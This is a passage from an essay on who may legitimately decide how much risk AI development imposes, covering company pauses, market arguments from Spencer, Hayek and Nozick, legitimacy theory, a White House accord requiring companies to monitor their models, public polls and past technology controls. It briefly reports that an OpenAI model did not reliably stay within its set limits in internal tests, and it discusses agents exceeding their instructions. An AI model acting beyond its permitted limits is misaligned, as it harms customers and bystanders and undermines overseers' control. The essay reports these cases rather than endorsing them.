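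OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Meta had delayed its Muse system, which includes personal AI agents, by several months to work on safety and security. Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta had done this without first asking its rivals to wait.

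Both decisions support Huang's position. Each company held back a product it had doubts about, though no new law required it to. Customers would also have suffered much of the harm from an agent that exceeded its instructions, so commercial pressure is a natural explanation. Commercial pressure explains the training pauses less well, since no customer uses a model that is still in training, but a company might still fear that another test going wrong would damage its reputation.

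Customers as a group evidently didn't leave OpenAI after the July attack. Reports put its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at more than $40 billion in mid-August and close to $70 billion at the end of September, although the later figure came from unnamed sources. In August, Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. OpenAI's sales might have grown even faster without the attack, which nobody can observe, but a manager looking at those figures would not have concluded that the incident had been ruinous.

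Investors may have been harder to please than customers. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* that Altman said in September that OpenAI would postpone its stock market flotation until 2027. A company preparing to sell shares has to explain its risks to buyers, so the delay could reflect market discipline from investors. It could equally be a way to avoid shareholders' demands for speed.

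### Customers or courts?

Companies can rarely be sure which fear made them careful, and outsiders are even less able to tell. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse because it was the right thing "for people and for us". In the preceding months, Meta had faced several liability lawsuits unrelated to AI, so its managers had recent reasons to think about courts as well as customers.

In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The company introduced parental controls the next month. It may have been responding to the lawsuit, to the death itself, or to the risk of losing subscribers, since parents are also customers and newspapers covered the case widely. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's lawyers could foresee claims like the one California's attorney general brought later in 2026.

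Developers also face market pressure from their own staff, because skilled researchers are scarce and a company that frightens them may lose them to a rival. Ingham reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Many AI employees had also signed the July letter on pacing.

Huang and Zuckerberg can fairly claim that developers sometimes slow down without a new law, but not that the market alone caused this. Every one of these companies already operated under liability law, which Zuckerberg named as one of his reasons. Amodei's supporters can fairly point to the abandoned pledge and the harm done to companies outside the tests. However, not every incident is proof of a race, since a careful developer with plenty of time could also misconfigure a test.

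Better evidence would come from comparing harms to customers with harms to other people. If developers quickly fixed faults that annoyed paying users but left similar faults that hurt strangers, this would suggest that pressure from customers was the main restraint and that strangers needed legal protection. A change in liability law in one country but not another would provide another test, especially if the same company sold the same model in both. Court cases may also force companies to produce emails in which their managers discussed whether to pause.

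## What makes a market outcome or a public decision legitimate?

Suppose such an email showed that a developer's managers had estimated the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand and decided to carry on. Even if they had judged the odds correctly and weighed them conscientiously, a stranger who would have died in the disaster could ask who gave them the right to accept that risk for her. Her complaint is about who may decide, so it would remain even if market pressure made every developer careful.

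Some defenders of markets answer that competition has already tested whatever survives it. Others answer that buyers and sellers agreed to the deal.

### From "it survived" to "it is justified"

Herbert Spencer believed that the course of evolution could help show people how they ought to live. In *Evolution and Ethics* (1894), the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but he pointed out that immoral ones had too, and that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Explaining how both kinds of feeling arose gives nobody a reason to prefer one to the other.

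Huxley partly blamed the word "fittest", which people hear as "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he wrote, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. If it grew hotter, only tropical species might flourish in the Thames valley. He concluded that societies make moral progress by resisting the struggle for existence and helping as many people as possible to survive. He probably exaggerated when he called virtue opposed "in all respects" to what brings success in that struggle, since keeping promises often helps a baker retain customers. But we can only find out whether success and virtue coincide by judging them separately.

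The philosopher G. E. Moore identified the gap in Spencer's reasoning more precisely in "Naturalistic Ethics", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He remarks that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of the fittest to survive. Spencer had argued at length that peaceful cooperation was "more evolved" than fighting, then declared that it had gained "ethical sanction". Moore replies that Spencer had described how conduct develops without arguing that later conduct is better.

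Moore acknowledged that Spencer elsewhere argues that more evolved conduct is better because it produces more life, and life on the whole contains more pleasure than pain. Even someone who values only pleasure can reject this argument. Suppose a million people each have a surplus of 1 unit of pleasure over pain, while in a smaller society 100,000 people each have a surplus of 20. The larger society has ten times as much life but only half as much net pleasure.

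Moore used the term "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of identifying goodness with some natural property. He connected it with his theory that goodness is simple and unanalysable, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* describes. Many philosophers reject that theory, but the objection to Spencer needs only an older principle, usually credited to David Hume, that conclusions about what ought to be don't follow from premises that are purely about what is. "This technology won in the market" is a statement of fact. To conclude that the law ought to permit it, one has to add something like "people should be free to use what they choose to buy".

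Adding such a premise is fine as long as one defends it. Moore himself allowed that evolution might have been progress on the whole, but anyone who says so has to examine the details, because a development can be good overall and bad in parts. The claim that vaccines, electric light and passenger lifts have improved people's lives is a respectable one of this kind, but it relies on a judgement about what makes a life go well.

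### Hayek's cockroaches and the burden of proof

Critics have often accused Hayek of repeating Spencer's mistake. *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems* (Whitman, 1998) collects their charges, including one sociologist's conclusion that Hayek would have to find even Nazism acceptable. Whitman thinks the critics are mistaken, and Hayek's texts support him. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek denies that evolved traditions are necessarily good, just as he denies that cockroaches have moral value because they have survived so long. He adds that rulers have often interfered by force in cultural evolution, which is a further reason to examine the rules it produced.

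He argues that anyone who understands how traditions evolved will tend to give established rules the benefit of the doubt and place the burden of proof on reformers. People can benefit from following a rule without knowing why it works. The economist Thomas Sowell makes a similar point in *The Moral Glue*, his review of the book in Reason. A person may sensibly buy a brand of shoes because it is comfortable, without studying the anatomy of the foot. The comparison suits rules whose effects fall on the people who follow them, since they can notice a bad result as they would notice an uncomfortable shoe. It doesn't suit cases where the harm falls on others, such as leaded petrol, because drivers didn't feel what it did to other people's children.

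Hayek was also thinking of particular rules, above all private property, which he traced back to the ancient Mediterranean. He predicted that discarding such traditions would doom much of mankind to poverty and death. That is a strong reason to be careful with property law, but it gives much less support to an AI model that a company released last spring, which has no comparable record. A conservative could even use the presumption in favor of tradition to oppose the model if it threatened long-established practices, such as working for a living.

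Whitman uses biology to argue that survival is weaker evidence of quality when conditions change quickly. The usual argument that selection produces ideal results assumes unlimited time and stable surroundings, but species keep traits that suited an earlier environment, such as the muscles that once turned our ancestors' ears towards a sound. Liability rules that developed around carts and steam boilers may be out of date for AI agents in the same way, or they may work perfectly well. To find out, one has to examine how they work rather than rely on their age.

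Even some of Hayek's allies thought he trusted evolution too much. *Hayek and the Forces of History* recalls a 1982 meeting in the Austrian Alps where a group of economists discussed drafts of his book for two days and remained sceptical. The paper shares much of Hayek's outlook, but not what looks like his "faith in the beneficent working of the evolutionary process".

In much of his work Hayek recommends the market as a desirable order, yet in *The Fatal Conceit* he writes that "evolution cannot be just" and doubts that it had much to do with happiness. The economist Viktor Vanberg discussed this tension at a workshop in Freiburg, according to Darwinian Conservatism's *The Freiburg Workshop (4)* (2013). His solution is that the market frustrates some desires, such as the wish to live in a small group with shared aims, but satisfies others better than any alternative does. It prevailed because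 it offered people a more attractive place to live, and Hayek himself says that people usually choose civilisation if they can. This solution saves the argument but changes its basis, since the market is now justified by people's choice of it, and its survival is at most evidence of that choice.

### Does it matter whether anyone designed it?

In a 2009 essay for Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, the lawyer Timothy Sandefur argued against treating statutes as suspect just because they have authors and markets do not. A new company policy looks designed to the staff, because an executive thought of it and imposed it. To someone watching the whole economy, the same policy is one experiment among thousands in a spontaneous order. Laws can also be seen both ways. The American constitution had authors, but they built on centuries of English common law.

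Sandefur imagines an architect laying out a college campus. A follower of Hayek advises him to wait a year, see where the students walk and put the pavements there. When the architect comes back, the adviser tells him to wait again, because there are new students with different habits. Somebody eventually has to decide, and the idea of spontaneous order provides no rule for when.

By this reasoning, California's law on AI auditors is as much a part of the wider order as any chatbot. Other states may copy it, ignore it or learn from its failure. An admirer of spontaneous order may think the law is bad, but needs a better objection than that legislators designed it. Sandefur draws a comparison with evolution, which gives a lion no guidance on whether to eat a particular antelope.

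Several of Hayek's defenders replied that the distinction between designed and spontaneous orders is real. Cato Unbound's *The Light “Between the Lines” Is Doing All the Work* summarises John Hasnas's test, which is that a designed order has a final decision maker and a spontaneous order does not. Studies in Emergent Order's *Timothy Sandefur, F. A. Hayek and Spontaneous Order* (2010) similarly objects that Sandefur misses Hayek's contrast between a spontaneous order and an organisation that serves a purpose. Hasnas's test easily distinguishes a ministry that fixes the price of bread from a town's bakeries. The most advanced AI is harder to classify because a handful of companies, each with a chief executive, make most of the important decisions.

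The economist Daniel Klein concedes more but makes a stronger argument in *Liberty Between the Lines in a Statist and Modernist Age* (2010). He accepts that the label "spontaneous" depends on the frame, but says that some frames matter more than others in politics. Hayek often used "spontaneous" to mean "free", and Klein understands freedom as other people "not messing with one's stuff". Klein's central claim is that the freer of two policies is, by and large, better, so those who want to interfere bear the burden of proof, even if the interference is already law.

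Klein's presumption can conflict with Hayek's. For example, Hayek's favours keeping a century-old licensing law, while Klein's favours repealing it. People who invoke a "burden of proof" against regulation should therefore say which presumption they mean.

Sandefur answered Klein by imagining a city of walled communities, each with its own customs. In some, people beat their children or flog sailors. Competition among the communities might improve these customs, but only if residents can move out. If one community locks its gates, somebody has to insist on a right to leave, which is a principle of justice that competition didn't produce. Sandefur seems right about this, and Klein, who would like more people to defend liberty openly, need not disagree.

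But if the argument rests on liberty, it protects bystanders as well as developers. Someone who catches a virus that escaped from another person's laboratory has suffered severe interference. Klein also acknowledges that a measure may restrict liberty directly and still increase it overall, and asks whether America's part in the war against Hitler did so. A speed limit on AI development raises the same difficulty, because it restricts developers today but might spare everyone a greater loss of freedom later.

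### Consent, and the people nobody asked

When a woman buys a loaf of bread, she and the baker both prefer the trade to keeping what they have, and neither has to justify it to a committee. Robert Nozick built a theory of justice on exchanges like this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay Wilt Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play, which earns him $250,000 over a season. If the fans were entitled to their money and chose to give it to him, Nozick sees no injustice in Chamberlain having it.

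Consent is a much better defence of markets than survival because it rests on a moral premise that survival lacks, that people may dispose of what is theirs. The result doesn't have to be good by anybody else's standards. The buyer does have to know roughly what she is getting and be free to refuse. Someone who clicks "agree" under forty pages of terms meets these conditions rather poorly, but a great many purchases meet them well enough.

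Nozick's argument also depends on his remark that third parties still have their legitimate shares after the exchange. A neighbour who stayed at home loses nothing when fans pay to watch Chamberlain play basketball. The remark does not hold for leaded petrol, which harmed children who had no part in the deal between the refiner and the driver.

Risk complicates the matter because most people who face a danger are never harmed. Suppose a company's new model gives each of 300 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. About 300 of them will probably die, but nobody can know in advance which ones. The company's customers may have accepted this risk, but the others haven't, and they can't avoid it by not buying the product.

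Requiring consent for every risk would stop people from driving to work, because every driver slightly endangers pedestrians. But allowing any risk as long as no harm results would let a man play Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger. Nozick considered letting people take risks if they compensate those they harm. However, nobody can compensate the dead, and he recognised that people would still fear some harms even if they expected payment for them.

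The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested a more practical principle in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that right gives way when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving more or less meets this standard, because the pedestrians it endangers also ride in cars and eat food delivered by lorry, and the same speed limits apply to every driver.

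AI's ordinary risks may also satisfy the principle. Someone libelled in a chatbot's output may use chatbots at work, and can go to court. A risk of catastrophe fits the principle badly if a few companies each decide how much of it to create. Bystanders may gain something from the companies' success, but they had no part in setting the level of risk and have no similar power over the companies.

Defenders of markets can fairly reply that people who would die because of a delay never accepted that risk either. If each of eight billion people had a veto, some would block every new technology and others would block every attempt to restrain one. Individual consent therefore can't settle the conflict. Somebody has to decide for people who disagree, and those who lose need some reason to go along with the decision.

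### Standards for public authority

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, or government by the people, from output legitimacy, or government for the people. If a town council allows a fireworks factory to open next to a school, residents might accept the decision because they elected the council and had a chance to speak, which is input legitimacy. They might also accept it because the factory created jobs and operated safely, which is output legitimacy.

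In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added what happens between participation and results, which she called throughput. In the town, this covers whether the council published the safety report, whether a councillor owned shares in the factory and whether an angry parent could get a proper hearing. Schmidt argues that participation and results can partly make up for each other, but that good procedure can't replace either of them and bad procedure can ruin both. If the councillor took a bribe, the high turnout at the election will do little to reassure residents.

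Results are a poor basis for authority over irreversible harm, because an authority can earn trust through results only by building up a record. A factory inspector can point to twenty years without an explosion, but nobody has a record of safely handling the first AI system capable of a global disaster. Legitimacy therefore has to depend more on participation and procedure at the start.

International bodies are harder to judge, since no world electorate chooses them. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed criteria in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006):

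- Democratic states continue to consent to the body.
- It respects the most basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that no readily available alternative would clearly exceed.
- Its conduct matches its own stated goals and procedures.
- It gives outsiders enough reliable information to judge its work and to challenge it, including over its goals.

Some writers don't think state consent is enough by itself, partly because a weak state may have little real choice about joining. Their demand for information matters a good deal for AI, where companies hold much of the evidence about danger.

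Philip Pettit is more concerned with arbitrary power, meaning the power to interfere in people's lives without having to take account of their interests. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are free only if nobody has such power over them. A slave whose kindly master goes years without beating him is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Companies can hold arbitrary power, as governments can. Under a test Pettit proposes in later work, you should be able to regard a public decision that goes against you as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile will.

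Pettit's standard poses a problem for both sides of the AI dispute. A conscientious developer that could endanger millions of people but chooses not to is in the position of the kindly master. So is an agency that may license or refuse each AI company as it pleases. Hayek's requirement that anyone who meets a published standard be legally entitled to a certificate would remove much of the agency's arbitrary power.

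### The White House accord and four other ways to decide

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* lists the signatories as Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Each company undertakes four things:

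- It will monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers involving computer security, biology and chemistry, and will make sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it as well.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company corrects any faults.

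The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories did accept that turning the steps into law over time might make sense, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

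In early December the companies and the administration agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. Their promise about the board committee is rather weak, since they only "will aim to" have it meet by then.

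The accord may still have some legal effect. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might face a claim that it deceived its customers. The possibility of such a claim would give the commission some leverage, but it would hardly help a bystander who wanted a stricter audit.

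The standards for public authority can be applied to the accord and to four other ways of deciding how much risk an AI system may create.

| Decision | Who takes part? | How open is the procedure? | What about results? | Can people at risk check the power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company releases a product | Buyers choose; bystanders have no say | Mostly internal, within existing law | Often good for buyers; the company may ignore losses to others | Courts can award damages, usually after the harm |
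| A company pauses by itself | Only people in the company | Managers may keep their reasons private | May prevent harm, unless rivals carry on | Hardly; managers can resume when they like |
| White House accord | An elected president and six companies; Congress did not vote | Outside audits, but the companies choose how to test | Too early to judge | Weakly; there is no formal enforcement |
| A statute | Citizens, through the legislators they elect | Public debate, a published text and review by courts | Depend on the law and its enforcement | Yes, where elections and courts work; foreigners have no vote |
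| A treaty | Citizens only through governments, some of them unelected | Often private talks, then public ratification | Depend on who joins and what inspectors can verify | Partly; one country's voters can seldom change the terms |

The company's pause deserves a better rating than it gets in the table. People outside OpenAI had no say when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but they had less need of one than they would for a release, because a release may endanger strangers, while a pause mostly denies customers a product they had no right to demand. Such pauses become a problem when the public has to rely on them, because a company can easily change its mind, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its pledge.

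The accord improves procedure more than participation. An outside auditor may find faults that the company's staff missed, but the report goes to a committee of the company's board, and the public may never see it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which Trump announced in October and which may give other groups a hearing. It is to work with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, and to report within 120 days. These groups would have no vote, and the officials could ignore them.

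A statute does best on participation and procedure, but a legislature can pass a foolish law fairly, and an industry lobbyist may have drafted much of it. Citizens still have better grounds to obey a foolish law than a foolish company policy, because they can campaign to repeal the law and vote against the people who passed it.

### Voters who know little and people without a vote

Few voters could explain how developers train a language model. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right not to live under the decisions of an incompetent electorate, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. His argument is especially strong for a technology that changes every few months.

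The argument for deferring to experts applies better to some parts of a decision than to others. Experts should estimate how likely a system is to cause a disaster. But two engineers who agree that the chance is one in 10,000 a year may disagree about whether a cure for dementia would justify that risk. Neither has special authority to decide that for the people who would bear it. A legislature can leave the estimate to specialists and decide for itself how much danger the country should accept. Buyers of AI products are no better informed than voters, so voters' ignorance is not a reason to hand the decision to the market.

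Ordinary citizens can also learn. In 2016 and 2017 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 people chosen to resemble the population, spent several weekends hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners about abortion. Most members recommended replacing the constitutional ban, and about 66 per cent of voters voted to remove it in a 2018 referendum. An assembly on AI would face an added difficulty, because many of the people who best understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them.

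National democracy also leaves out most of the people whom AI may harm. A Kenyan can't vote for Congress, although an American law on AI may affect her a good deal. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that if everyone a decision might affect deserves a say, nearly everybody in the world deserves a say in nearly everything. No parliament could work that way, but states can take smaller steps, such as letting foreigners sue for damage and consulting other governments before allowing a dangerous release. The market doesn't solve the problem either, since it gives people influence in proportion to what they can spend.

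People who are not yet born can neither vote nor buy anything. Since 2016 Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but can't veto them. The commissioner has to guess what future people would want. Both sides of the AI dispute claim to know, with accelerationists citing the abundance future people would enjoy and their opponents citing the disaster they would inherit. Future people would at least have reason to want some choices left to them, which counts against any irreversible step that could be delayed with little harm.

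### A world authority that nobody could leave

If developers anywhere can endanger people everywhere, a national law may not be enough. Bostrom's singleton would solve that problem by putting a single decision maker in charge of the world. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant feared that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. That collapse might be less likely today, because AI could help such a government watch everybody, and machines could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

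Sandefur's point about the right to leave applies to a world government too. People have escaped bad governments by crossing a border, but under a world government they would have nowhere to go.

A world authority set up to prevent an AI catastrophe could become a permanent tyranny. That harm would also be irreversible, so both risks belong in the same calculation. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent without the authority and 2 per cent with it, but the authority brings a separate 4 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. Someone who thinks these outcomes equally bad should reject the authority, because it raises the total risk from 5 to 6 per cent. If the chance of tyranny were only 1 per cent, the total would fall to 3 per cent and they should accept it. These figures are invented, and a real estimate would also have to include the risk that, without a world authority, a company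 or a single state uses AI to seize power.

The risk of tyranny depends on what powers the authority has. An inspectorate that counts AI chips and publishes its findings is far less dangerous than a body that owns all the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and can report violations to the United Nations Security Council, but it has no troops. States could also set up an AI inspectorate that would lapse after ten years unless they renewed it, and let national courts hear complaints against it. However, a body too weak to oppress anyone may also be too weak to stop a determined government. The tyranny objection is therefore a strong reason to reject a world government but a much weaker reason to reject inspections. Amodei's proposals, which rely on agreements between states, are closer to inspections.

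### What the public wants

In a Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Nine per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules. Gallup's partner in the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, so its influence is unlikely to explain the result.

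The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. Sixty-four per cent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported fast development with little regulation. In March 2026 an NBC News poll of registered voters found that 57 per cent thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, while 34 per cent thought the opposite.

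Gallup told people that safety rules might slow AI down, but not that a slower pace might delay new medicines or help China. Some of the 80 per cent might have answered differently if they had been told this. Support for safety rules may also have grown since, because all three surveys came before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

People can also want rules without trusting those who would write them. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 55 per cent did. In the United States, 44 per cent did and 47 per cent did not, so many Americans seem to want regulation from a government they don't trust to provide it.

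Even an overwhelming poll would establish legitimacy only in the descriptive sense. A majority may accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority, or accept an authority because it lied to them. Respondents also answer within seconds, usually without hearing the other side, and face no consequences if they are wrong. An election gives an authority a better claim because voters act under known rules that winners and losers have both agreed to, and they can reverse the result later.

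Polls are more useful as evidence against a claim of consent than as a mandate for government action. A company might say the public has tacitly accepted the risks of superhuman AI, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. That claim looks very weak if most people tell pollsters they don't want anyone to build superhuman AI yet. But the same poll doesn't give a government the right to ban it. That right has to come from a constitution and a proper vote.

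The best-known attempt to make public support a formal condition is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year.

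The signatories treat public support as necessary but not sufficient. Proving a system safe would not entitle a company to transform everyone's life without asking, and an unsafe system would remain unacceptable even if a frightened or dazzled public supported it. This fits the difference between acceptance and right fairly well. But the signatories don't specify whose support would count, how large a majority it would take or who would measure it. Americans might agree to a system that Indians refused, for example, even though both would face the same risk.

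The prohibition would need authority of its own, and a petition can't provide it because its signatories chose themselves. A legislature could impose the ban in its own country, and a treaty could extend it to others. Either could also set out in advance how the public would be asked whether to lift it. Citizens' assemblies like Ireland's, held in many countries, would be a better way to ask than a poll, and they could begin before any company claimed to be ready.

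## Has deliberate control of powerful technologies worked?

A ban on superintelligence could have overwhelming public support and still fail, because a government might sign the treaty and carry on in secret. States, companies and scientists have tried to restrain powerful technologies before, with mixed results. We can compare these attempts by asking how much someone could gain by defecting (going ahead while others held back), whether there was a substitute, whether others could detect a breach, and what happened.

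### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. More than sixty years later, nine have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa secretly built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan started work towards a bomb and stopped.

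Countries had much to gain from defecting and building nuclear weapons, since hardly anything else deters an invasion so well. For American allies, the United States' promise to defend them was a partial substitute. That promise also gave Washington leverage over them, which it used in the 1970s to press South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programs.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Breaches are fairly easy to detect, because making the material for a bomb takes a reactor or a large enrichment plant. But inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme in the 1980s, after which many states accepted more intrusive inspections. The Global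 Governance Forum's *Lessons from Existing WMD Multilateral Programmes and Platforms* (2024) counts 191 parties to the treaty and only five countries outside it, four of which have nuclear weapons.

The treaty doesn't explain all of the gap between Kennedy's forecast and the outcome. He was arguing for a nuclear test ban when he gave his figures, so he had a reason to choose alarming ones, and some countries would have held back even without the treaty. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the treaty's effect from the earlier intentions of the states that joined it, and concluded that the treaty had played an important part in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

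The treaty is now under strain. Its members review it every five years, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that one delegation insisted that the document criticise Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the document no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) finds that the members were still divided in November over disarmament, the spread of weapons and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

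The nuclear powers' restraint is also weakening. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026) notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired on 5 February 2026. The world had about 12,200 warheads in January 2026, down from a peak of roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s. But The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal* (2026) reports that the number ready for use rose from 3,912 to 4,012 in a year, and that North Korea's arsenal grew from 50 warheads to 60. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks armaments, says states increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power.

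An earlier article, *Our WMD treaties are working*, argues that these treaties have curbed both the spread and the use of weapons of mass destruction. The claim about spread still seems right. The obligation to disarm has achieved much less, and the states that agreed in return not to acquire nuclear weapons may not hold to that forever.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty first required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required them to stop.

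Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls ozone-depleting substances. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), which experts prepared for the United Nations, reports that countries have phased out close to 99 per cent of the controlled substances. If countries keep to the rules, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica.

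A country had little to gain by defecting from the Montreal Protocol. The cost of chlorofluorocarbons was a small part of the price of a refrigerator, and American officials calculated that the United States would benefit from giving them up even if no other country did. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid poorer countries' extra costs.

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, many uses of CFCs had no good substitutes. The prospect of a ban helped to produce them, which made the ban easy to keep. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had wound down its search for alternatives around 1980, when it no longer expected strict rules, and resumed it when rules became likely. Electronics firms had considered one CFC essential for cleaning circuit boards, but many found that water or a different way of soldering would do.

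Air samples can reveal cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone the most worrying experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They decided that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not live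 outside them.

The American National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules in 1976, but the rules bound only laboratories that took federal money. Breaking them offered a head start of perhaps a few months, which mattered a lot to scientists racing to make human insulin. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA before the institutes had certified it. They destroyed the results, but word got out and a Senate committee questioned them.

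The rules also gave an advantage to teams that could avoid them. The start-up Genentech and its partners avoided the strictest precautions by building the insulin gene from chemicals, and made human insulin in 1978. A rival Harvard team wanted to use natural human DNA, so it had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England, where it found that its samples were contaminated. The institutes began to relax the rules soon afterwards, as years of work produced no sign of the feared diseases.

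Control here meant a short delay and safer methods, and no known epidemic followed. Nobody can tell how much the precautions contributed, because the danger may have been small anyway. Scientists also had good reason to comply, since they wanted grants, published their results, and could have been the first people harmed by an accident.

The Soviet army had different incentives. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, which came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet government ran a secret biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff, who used the new genetic methods to try to make germs resistant to antibiotics. Western governments understood how large the programme was only after one of its directors defected in 1989.

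### Cloned and edited babies

Scottish scientists produced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Dozens of countries then banned human reproductive cloning. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human, although a Chinese team cloned monkeys in 2018. A private clinic could probably hide an attempt, so the risk of being caught doesn't explain much of the restraint. Parents have other ways to have children, and cloning is dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs.

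Barnett and colleagues discount this case because human cloning would take decades to give anybody an advantage. The cloning of polo ponies gives their argument some support. A good clone of a champion pony can play within a few years, so breeders in Argentina have produced many of them. In 2016 the player Adolfo Cambiaso won the country's most important tournament riding six clones of the same mare.

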